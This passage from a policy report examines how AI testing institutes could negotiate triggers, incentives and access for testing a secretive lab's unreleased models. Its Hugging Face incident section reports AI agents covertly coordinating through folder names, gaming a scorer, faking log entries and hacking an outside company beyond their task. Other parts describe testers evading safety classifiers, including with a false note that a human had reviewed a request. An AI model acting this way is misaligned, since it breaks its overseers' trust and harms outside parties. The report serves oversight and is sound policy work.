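An institute can partly address this by agreeing with the lab on a frozen copy of the model, a list of the tools attached to it, and the computation allowed per answer. The lab should measure later changes against that tested copy rather than the previous day's version, so that small ones add up. Kwon and Casper report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already treats added tools and increased computation per answer as possible reasons for a new assessment, but lets the company judge whether a change is material.

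### First internal use

Another option is to start the duty at first internal use, which at a lab like SSI may be the last step of all.

In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues that testing just before a launch does nothing about theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company. Once a company has trained a model, the weights can be stolen even if it withdraws the product. METR concluded that labs should at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

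Apollo's April 2025 report focuses on companies using a model for AI research. A scheming model could plant flaws in its successors while appearing safe, and the company would be relying on that model to help find them. Stix and colleagues therefore want qualified experts to test for scheming before internal use begins, and suggest sharing the results with selected government agencies. They address their recommendations to companies, so officials can cite the report when arguing for access, but it gives them no power to require it.

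Both arguments apply well to SSI, where the only people using a model are the ones building the next one. They also don't depend on the model being exceptionally strong. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

Some policies already use internal deployment as a trigger. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework covers agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) even when the company deploys them only internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper criticize both statutes for not defining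 "extensively". Both apply these duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which presumably excludes a company that sells nothing.

If the trigger is a decision to deploy a model internally, a company can avoid it by calling the use research, or miss it by accident. Two engineers might try the model, a team might adopt it the next month, and an automated system might depend on it by summer, without anyone ever deciding to deploy it. An official should therefore propose an event that access logs record, such as the first time anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model can use it, or the first time an automated system can call it.

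### Cost, false alarms and delay

The usual objections to testing this early are its cost, the false alarms it would raise and the time it would take.

Testing is expensive for a small institute. Public figures for government tests are hard to find, but METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives some idea of the cost. In six days it used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Five exercises of that size a year at one lab would cost $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's budget. Routine tests should cost less than investigating an incident, but CAISI would probably still need the lab to provide the computing.

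False alarms are more likely when the model is unfinished, since later training may remove a problem after people have spent weeks worrying about it. Kwon and Casper warn of a related danger, that drawing the line too narrowly could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. This objection seems fair against a rule that covers every experimental model, but weak against one that covers only the models staff rely on.

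A lab in a race would probably object most to the delay. If each test took the institute 14 days and nobody at the lab could use the new model meanwhile, the schedules calculated above would keep new models out of use for 34 to 69 days a year. The lab could keep working with its previous model during that time, so it would lose only the improvement. Testers could also shorten the wait by starting on a late checkpoint while training was still running.

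### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps by the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under one of them, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. This step is often described as a 14-day wait before internal use, but the full wording, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, leaves staff free to use the model for other work. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time.

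The commitment does not give government testers access during the 14 days. It is useful to an institute as a precedent, because a leading lab has now accepted a pause between finishing a model and using it for its most valuable purpose. If SSI adopted the same wording, the commitment would cover nearly everything the company does, since its whole business is improving future models.

Amodei wants legislation to go much further. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, risk assessments each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could also block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has separately begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.

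Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race stopped altogether, finds the 14 days almost laughable. He calculates that the wait would add only 84 days if six more generations of models separate us from losing control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more welcoming. The forecasting group he writes for, the AI Futures Project, estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

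For an institute, whether testers can do useful work in two weeks matters more than whether two weeks is too short to slow the race. METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but visited three times over 18 days because the first set of data was incomplete. Two weeks looks feasible for a prepared team with working connections to the lab, but not for one that has to negotiate access after the two weeks begin.

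### A fixed calendar

An institute can also visit every three or six months. Unlike every other trigger, this one needs no information from the lab. Nobody has to count operations or define internal use, and the lab can't dispute when a visit is due.

California and New York require large developers to send state officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every quarter and to review their safety frameworks every year. The summaries do not include the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper note that neither law gives officials an independent way to check them.

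A lab can exploit fixed testing dates by finishing its strongest model the week after a visit. At the growth rate assumed in the first row of the table, effective compute rises about 2.3-fold in a quarter and 5.5-fold in six months, so twice-yearly visits allow more change between tests than the 4-fold rule does. In a slow year, the institute would spend money retesting nearly the same model. Fixed dates are best used as a backstop, where these faults are tolerable.

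### The Hugging Face break-in

A serious incident can also trigger a legal duty. New York requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California requires it within 15 days. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example of an incident such a duty might cover.

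From 7 July, OpenAI ran tests called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents. Of those that took part in the attack, about 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July one agent began leaving messages there by creating folders with the text in their names. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were taking part. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

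The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. They held back from submitting them because they expected the scoring program to check their records to see how they had got each flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the cheat would have worked. An official using ExploitGym scores as a capability milestone could have seen a very high score that was very weak evidence of the models' ability to exploit the specified flaws.

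The agents organized projects to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, and others tried to falsify their own records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents with little budget left agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own runs. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked steps, in which the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes METR found were small trials.

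The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there and learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for the site exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found that uploading a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code on them. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

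A release trigger would have missed nearly all of this, because OpenAI never planned to sell the main model involved. An internal-use trigger might also have missed it, since OpenAI was testing the model and most definitions put testing before use. An incident trigger would have caught it, but how early would depend on what counted as an incident. OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, 15 days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. If a lab has to report any case of a model obtaining access that its staff did not grant, officials could learn of it before an outside company is harmed.

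### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and the two agreed on terms on 29 July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period to examine as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators could address seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The topics included which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents hid their actions.

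The access was good in some respects. METR received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. When METR pointed out gaps in the first selection of about 285 records, OpenAI supplied far more.

But METR could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only ask for data. The terms did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would help. They also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI says agents went on to compromise its own infrastructure.

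OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that no unexplained redactions were important to its conclusions. It took no payment, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. METR also had so much material that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading.

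METR published its findings on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, which is quick for a complex inquiry. A full inquiry tracing the cause to particular training runs could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to OpenAI's restrictions and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, with legislation to compel that access for incidents above a set severity.

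For an institute, the most useful lesson is that an incident clause should require the lab to keep the model, its records and the affected systems in a state that testers can examine, and to let them run the model in isolation. Otherwise the lab may sensibly lock the model away before officials can test it.

### A combination to propose

No single trigger is good enough, but they fail in different ways, and an institute can choose a few that cover for each other. An institute writing to SSI could reasonably ask for this:

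| Event | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| Signing the agreement | Gives testers its strongest current model, as a baseline |
| A 4-fold rise in effective compute since the last tested copy, or six months, whichever comes first | Gives testers the new strongest model |
| Before anyone outside the training and testing team, or any automated system, uses a new frontier model | Tells the institute and waits 14 days while testers work |
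| A model obtains access that staff did not grant, or acts on outside systems without permission | Reports within 72 hours and preserves the model and records |

The 4-fold rule is a better starting point than the 2-fold one because CAISI probably could not staff five visits a year to every major lab. The six-month limit means a lab still gets tested if it understates its progress. When a new model is about to go into use, one test can satisfy both the second and third rows. Capability milestones should be part of the tests, with a high score leading to closer examination. A voluntary agreement with a named lab doesn't need to include total computation, though a legislature would need something like it to decide which labs a law covers.

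One weakness of the combination is that it depends heavily on honest reporting, since only the lab knows its effective compute and who is using which model. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile model might start running itself there without permission. Someone placed inside SSI could check its reports much better than an official reading them in Washington, but hosting such a person is a lot to ask of so small a company.

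It also leaves a gap during training, which is when OpenAI's agents started using unauthorized message boards. A breakthrough might make a model dangerous within weeks of a clean test result, and a model that learns continuously could pass through every stage without a clear point at which the 14 days begin. An institute could narrow these gaps by testing more often, but both sides may be unwilling to take on the extra burden.

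## What an institute can offer a lab with no products

SSI has no duty to accept any of these triggers, so an institute would have to give it a reason to accept them. Most of the reasons large developers cooperate depend on their having something to sell.

### Why large developers cooperate

Cooperation can make a launch easier. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI was working with the administration on its next model before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a Commerce Department directive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", but the public launch followed two weeks later.

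Some developers also sell to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. No published rule required testing in return, but a company has reason to stay on good terms with a customer that large.

Testing also helps a company's reputation. Anthropic lists evaluations by both institutes in its public *Voluntary commitments*, where customers and legislators can see them. Companies that cooperate may also influence later rules. The White House is considering giving September's accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and the companies that signed it are well placed to shape the wording.

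Finally, the testers find faults. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping developers strengthen their systems as one of the two purposes of this work. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

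SSI has no product launch that an institute could make easier and nothing to sell to the Pentagon. It cares about its reputation mainly among investors and the few researchers it wants to hire. Flaws in the filters that stop outsiders from misusing a chatbot hardly matter to SSI, because no outsiders use its model. But even without customers, SSI would have a use for testers who look for signs that a model is deceiving its developers or could break out of its test environment.

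Even companies with commercial reasons to cooperate sometimes withhold models from government testers. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although AISI's earlier findings had improved the company's defenses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Why a lab like SSI might refuse

SSI's method is its main asset. The company has no revenue, so its $32 billion valuation rests on its people and their unpublished ideas. Sutskever has said that the research focuses on neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to 卜, in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, and has said little else about it. A tester who only sends questions and reads the answers would learn little about how the model works, but might notice something revealing, such as that it keeps learning between questions. If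 rivals heard that CAISI had tested an SSI model, they would also learn that SSI had one worth testing.

The lab may also worry that putting the weights on a government computer creates another copy that could be stolen. Testers can avoid this by using the model on the lab's own machines, but an attacker might then get in through their connection.

Leaks are a related worry. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from release. But neither law stops a former official from telling a reporter that SSI's model is surprisingly good. Former officials have already talked to the press about CAISI's reporting lines.

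Testing could also take up much of a small lab's staff time. 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer. FutureSearch's estimate of 50 employees is probably closer, since The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that SSI discourages staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers for its Hugging Face inquiry. At a lab of 50, nine people would be 18% of the staff, probably including whoever is running the next training run.

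The hardest objection to answer is political. SSI might fear that if testers found strong hacking ability, officials would restrict the model or want it for themselves. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic shows how quickly a capability can become a government matter. Officials can't easily single out SSI while they don't know what it has. An official can promise to limit who sees the results, but CAISI's next director might not keep the promise.

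### What Nvidia got and what it paid

In July 2026 SSI let an outsider, NVIDIA, see its "closely guarded research" before NVIDIA invested. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, SSI wrote on X that the investment would "let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months" and that its research was now worth scaling. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) gives the widely reported figure of $5 billion for the investment.

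Besides getting a look at the research, Nvidia became a shareholder and won a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips, and SSI will help it develop future computing platforms. The deal resembles Nvidia's with Thinking Machines Lab, another company founded by a former OpenAI executive, which combined an investment with at least a gigawatt of the same Vera Rubin systems. This looks like Nvidia's usual way of winning prominent customers, so the deal isn't a sign that SSI has become more open in general.

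It is encouraging for an institute that SSI will give up some secrecy in return for something it wants. Nvidia got access before it paid, even though it sells chips to SSI's rivals. The timing probably helped too. SSI by then needed far more computing power, which gave it a good reason to answer Nvidia's questions that it might not have had a year earlier.

The comparison has limits. Nvidia is a shareholder and would lose money if SSI's secrets got out, while a government agency would lose only some trust. Nvidia also wanted to know whether the research was promising, which SSI wanted to show, but a tester would look for ways the model is dangerous. Neither company has said that Nvidia ran a model, so it may only have read results and talked to researchers.

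### Computing time and research grants

An institute cannot match Nvidia's reported offer of $5 billion, which is 500 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. At $2 per chip per hour, CAISI could rent about 570 chips for a year with its whole budget. At the speed assumed for the earlier training example, those chips would perform about 7×10^24 operations, or 7% of a training run of 10^26 operations.

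Britain has more to offer, but not enough to matter to SSI. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and would take roughly a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations if it did nothing else. AISI's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with about £15 million, funds research on keeping AI systems under control. Its grants are up to £1 million, about one six-thousandth of what SSI has raised, and some recipients also get cloud computing.

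AISI could still use the grants to help SSI indirectly, by paying university researchers to work on a problem that SSI cares about but can't spare staff for. SSI would get the results without revealing its own methods. That could start a relationship, but it would be a weak reason for SSI to hand over a model.

A lab that multiplies its computing power tenfold needs electricity and somewhere to put the machines. The Energy Department has offered land at some of its sites for private AI data centers, but CAISI cannot promise a lab land or electricity. If SSI rents its new computers from a cloud company, the cloud company, not SSI, needs the site.

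### Help against state-backed theft

SSI would need protection against theft even if it never released anything, and it seems to take the threat seriously. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company has job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals, before they enter its offices.

SSI can hire very good security engineers with its $8 billion, but it can't buy intelligence about which foreign services are trying to get into its network, and how. The NSA and the FBI may have that intelligence. Executive Order 14409 (published in the Federal Register) makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and the June security memorandum gives the NSA a mandate to help. The NSA already gives free security services to companies with defense contracts, although SSI is not known to have one.

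The order also requires the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. SSI could join without showing anyone its model, and might learn about vulnerabilities in software it uses.

All this would take up the time of scarce government specialists. SSI could lose more, because an agency that helps defend a network may learn a lot about what is on it. Many of the company's staff might reasonably trust the NSA less than they trust a private security firm. SSI would find briefings and advice easier to accept than government software on its machines.

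Security help is an awkward bargaining chip because the government should probably provide it anyway. If the FBI learned that a foreign intelligence service was about to copy SSI's model weights, it would be reckless to withhold the warning until SSI agreed to testing. So an official can offer security help to open a conversation, but can't credibly threaten to withhold the most valuable help.

### Classified threat knowledge and testers with clearances

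A company can't build a good test of whether its model would help someone make a nuclear weapon, because the details that make such help useful are classified. Government testers can have access to those details. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this kind of expertise, in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence, as something companies lack and governments can provide.

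The best precedent is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The two built an automated filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and Anthropic now runs it on its users' conversations. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it will share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that any developer can build something similar with the NNSA.

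SSI might want to know whether its model already contains knowledge that would make a theft far more serious. A filter for customers' conversations would be little use to it, since it has no products. Testers with security clearances could question the model themselves and tell SSI only how worried it should be, without revealing classified information. SSI's staff couldn't check the reasoning behind the answer, which is a real drawback for scientists. Few of the staff are likely to have clearances, and the United States normally grants these only to its citizens, while part of the company is in Tel Aviv.

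Cleared testers also reduce the risk of leaks, since they are used to keeping secrets and risk their careers if they don't. They could bring their own tests and do their own setup, so that SSI needs to assign only one engineer as a contact. This would tie up people, CAISI's scarcest resource, since a team of four that spends a month on SSI can't spend that month on Google.

### Legal cover for sharing safety information

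Rival companies that share information risk an antitrust suit if a court sees the exchange as collusion. The risk is low when one lab warns another that its agents have found a way out of a common test environment. It is much higher if several labs agree to delay training their next models until they understand the problem, because competitors would then be agreeing to hold back a product.

CAISI can't grant immunity, which would take an act of Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a partial precedent, protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. Congress let it lapse in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods, so a lab's lawyers would want to check that it is still in force. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to sue over a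 proposed arrangement. The lab would pay only legal fees and wait some time for the letter, but the letter doesn't stop a private company or a state from suing.

SSI has no known interest in telling its rivals anything. It might be more interested in hearing from them, because a lab of 50 people can't run tens of thousands of agents to find out what goes wrong when the agents find a way to communicate. CAISI could pass on warnings from other labs with the names removed. This needs little legal protection, since competitors don't deal directly with each other, and it would cost CAISI almost nothing. But the other labs would have to agree, and they might ask why a company that contributes nothing should receive their warnings.

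### Trusted-partner standing

SSI could also become a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409 and use its rivals' strongest models before the public can.

Access to the best models would be worth more than a few weeks' head start if those models stayed restricted. eWeek reported in September that only selected American organizations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A small lab that writes its own training software could do a lot with a better coding model than it can otherwise get.

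But the offer depends on other companies' models, and Anthropic would have to accept a competitor as a customer. SSI also runs no critical infrastructure, which early access under the order is meant to protect. Because SSI has an Israeli office, it would want to know before accepting whether the unpublished August framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, finds that unclear. Officials can hardly expect SSI to value a status whose terms it can't read.

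### A finding the lab can show its backers

An institute could also test a model in confidence and let the lab show the results to its investors. Suppose the testers spent two weeks trying to get SSI's model to break out of its test environment, hide its intentions or help with an attack. The testers would give SSI a report of what they tried and what happened. SSI could keep the report private or show it to an investor who had promised not to pass it on.

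SSI says it is developing AI that is "robustly aligned", and investors have very little means of checking this. If a government finding raised the value of the $32 billion company by even 1%, shareholders would gain $320 million, while CAISI would pay only for the testing. This is the only offer that could be worth far more to SSI than a small agency would spend on it. SSI would also have to give access to get the finding, whereas it could accept security briefings and still decline the tests.

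CAISI and AISI are not known to have written a finding for a developer's investors. NIST routinely states that mentioning a commercial product in its publications does not imply endorsement, and its lawyers would probably dislike the idea of writing for investors. Investors might also read "we found no way out in two weeks" as "the government says it is safe". Each finding should therefore state its date, the version tested and what the testers did not try, and the lab should have to show the whole report or none of it. A lab with a bad report would show none of it, but once investors know that such reports exist, they can ask for one and draw their own conclusions if the lab refuses.

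The main evidence against this offer's appeal is that Nvidia invested a very large sum without any known government finding. But unlike a pension fund, Nvidia has its own AI researchers to judge what they see.

### Whether inducements compromise the tester

An institute that has worked hard to win a lab over may not want to upset it. If CAISI's access to SSI depended on SSI's goodwill, a tester who found something alarming would know that a blunt report could end the relationship. METR admitted to a similar pressure in its OpenAI inquiry, although it took no payment. Favors could add to that pressure, because officials who had publicly celebrated a deal with SSI would look foolish if the first test went badly.

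Testing institutes already have some financial ties to AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed AISI's Alignment Project, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. None of this shows that either institute has softened a result, but it does mean that testers and developers are not fully separate even without inducements.

An inducement does much less damage if the institute offers it only in exchange for access. The institute should settle the offer before testing starts and deliver it whatever the testers find. An auditor whose client can withhold the fee after a bad report has a much worse conflict of interest than a tester whose agency has already given the lab what it promised.

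It also helps if different people make the offer and run the tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted and regulated the US nuclear industry until Congress split those jobs in 1974, largely because critics doubted that one agency could do both. The NSA could help SSI secure its weights while CAISI tested the model, so that CAISI would not be judging its own advice. The outside assessors that Liu suggested in the Federation of American Scientists article would separate the two roles further, because federally funded research centers take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

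Separation doesn't stop an institute from wanting to be invited back. The institute can reduce that problem by agreeing in advance that certain results, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, will go to a named official outside the testing team. It should also disclose to Congress what it has given each lab. Companies that already cooperate for nothing would then learn what SSI got, and some would ask for the same, which is a good reason to offer only what CAISI could give everyone.

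White House influence looks like a greater threat to CAISI's independence than anything CAISI could offer SSI. Providing a security briefing gives testers little reason to change a finding, but an instruction from the White House might.

### Which offers are likely to work

The table ranks the offers by how strongly they would probably attract a lab like SSI at the scale the government can now provide.

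| Offer | Lab's worry it helps with | Who has to agree | Likely pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and advice on state-backed theft | Theft of weights and methods | NSA or FBI | Strongest, but SSI could accept it without allowing tests |
| Confidential finding for the lab and its backers | Political use, if the lab controls who sees it | CAISI or AISI, with their lawyers | Strong if SSI needs to reassure investors or doubts its own safety tests |
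| Cleared testers with classified knowledge | Leaks and staff time | CAISI with the NSA or NNSA | Moderate |
| Warnings from other labs, with legal cover if needed | Staff time, by saving research | Other labs; Congress for immunity | Moderate, and cheap to try |
| Trusted-partner standing | None | The government and rival developers | Weak while the terms are secret |
| Computing time and grants | None | CAISI, AISI or the Energy Department | Very weak at current budgets |

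The bottom of the table is the most reliable part because it rests on arithmetic. SSI would certainly want more computing power, but an institute can't supply enough to matter. The top rests on SSI's visible habits and one commercial deal. There is no public record of any government making SSI an offer, or of how SSI replied. The ranking of the middle rows is mostly a guess, and the large developers' behavior is little help there because they have products to protect.

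An official could improve on the ranking with little effort by asking SSI what it would want. Anthropic's work with the institutes began as consultations and later grew into access to its systems at various stages of development. A security briefing for two or three of SSI's staff, with no request for access to its model, would be a similarly modest start.

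## Agreeing terms and testing an unreleased model

If a lab like SSI agrees in principle to a test, it still has to settle with the institute what the testers will get and what will happen afterward. NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't mention secrecy or how a company can leave, so the tests the institutes have run since 2024 are the best guide to what a lab might accept.

### How the institutes have tested models

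In late 2024 the American institute, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before each was released. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards.

Each institute ran its own tests. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff working on Claude first tried their tests on practice tasks and read the records by hand to find anything holding the model back. They adjusted the instructions and software, then ran the full set of tasks. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It received a goal, proposed an action such as a command to type, saw the result and carried on until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

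The scores now look modest. American testers gave both models the same 40 public hacking challenges. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. With ten tries at each challenge, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes could usually get past Claude's safeguards. They gave the companies their findings before release and warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment that either model was safe to release.

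In 2025 the institutes moved toward longer projects. From May to August, AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two met roughly every week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. CAISI at first thought that the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

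Anthropic had both institutes attack its classifiers, the filters it uses to catch attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Testers found that a request could get past an early version if it included a false note saying a human had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the whole system instead of fixing only that flaw.

The closest precedent for a lab like SSI is UK AISI's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but held back from general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview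 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

So an institute can test a model well even if the public can't use it. But Anthropic had been working with AISI for well over a year by then and had other models to sell, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what SSI would accept.

### Which checkpoint

A lab may prefer to offer an older checkpoint, because it is less secret and the staff know its quirks. An institute should ask for the strongest version that any employee or automated system can use on the day testing starts. An institute that waits for an announcement will start testing after the model is already in use inside the lab. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

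UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the results. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had finished it in 3. With only ten attempts each, two equally able models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial network that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

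Testing a very early checkpoint can lead testers to underestimate a model. The o1 version that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and staff had to write software to help it recover from errors. The institutes warned in their report that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

The lab may produce a better model while testers are working on the agreed frozen copy, so the agreement should cover what happens then. The lab can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. Testers who watch the lab load the model can check the hash then and again at the end of the test.

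### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Black-box access lets testers send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives a full view of them and lets testers fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. The table lists what an institute might request at each level.

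| What testers get | What they can learn | What the lab risks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with normal safeguards on | What an ordinary user could do | Very little |
| Answers with safeguards reduced | What a thief could do | Leaks of dangerous answers |
| The model's full written reasoning | Whether it cheats or suspects a test | Clues to how the lab trained it |
| The probability of each possible next word | More precise scores from fewer attempts | Clues to the model's size and design |
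| Fine-tuning | How easily more training brings out hidden abilities | A more dangerous version of the model |
| The model's internal activity, or the weights | What the model's answers may hide | Reverse engineering or theft |
| Internal documents | Blind spots in the lab's own tests | Disclosure of its methods |

Large companies usually agree to give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards, plus some documents. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that a normal version would refuse, and let testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, a list of known weaknesses and the live scores from its classifiers. AISI staff have attributed the quality of their results to this depth of access.

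SSI may never have built most of these safeguards, so the version its staff use may already comply with almost any request. SSI would worry about revealing its methods. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, so access to those probabilities is a poor thing to insist on at a first meeting.

An institute should insist on seeing a model's full written reasoning, because without it testers can only guess why the model did something. When AISI studied how models cheat on its tests, it had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Fine-tuning allows a compromise in which the lab's engineers do the extra training to the testers' instructions, and the testers then question the resulting model without handling the weights.

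The most useful documents would be the lab's own test results, a list of the tools attached to the model, and records of what it has done in ordinary use. The testers can read these at the lab and leave them there.

### Where the test runs and who holds the weights

The lab can keep the weights and either let testers connect from their own offices or bring them to its premises. It can also copy the weights to a government computer, which would let testers use classified questions without showing them to the lab.

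For a first test at SSI, bringing the testers to the lab looks best. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, published the paper with support from Google. It covers private evaluators rather than governments, but the risks are much the same. If the weights stay at the lab and testers use its terminals, there is no outside connection for an attacker to hijack, and accounts that expire automatically can end the testers' access.

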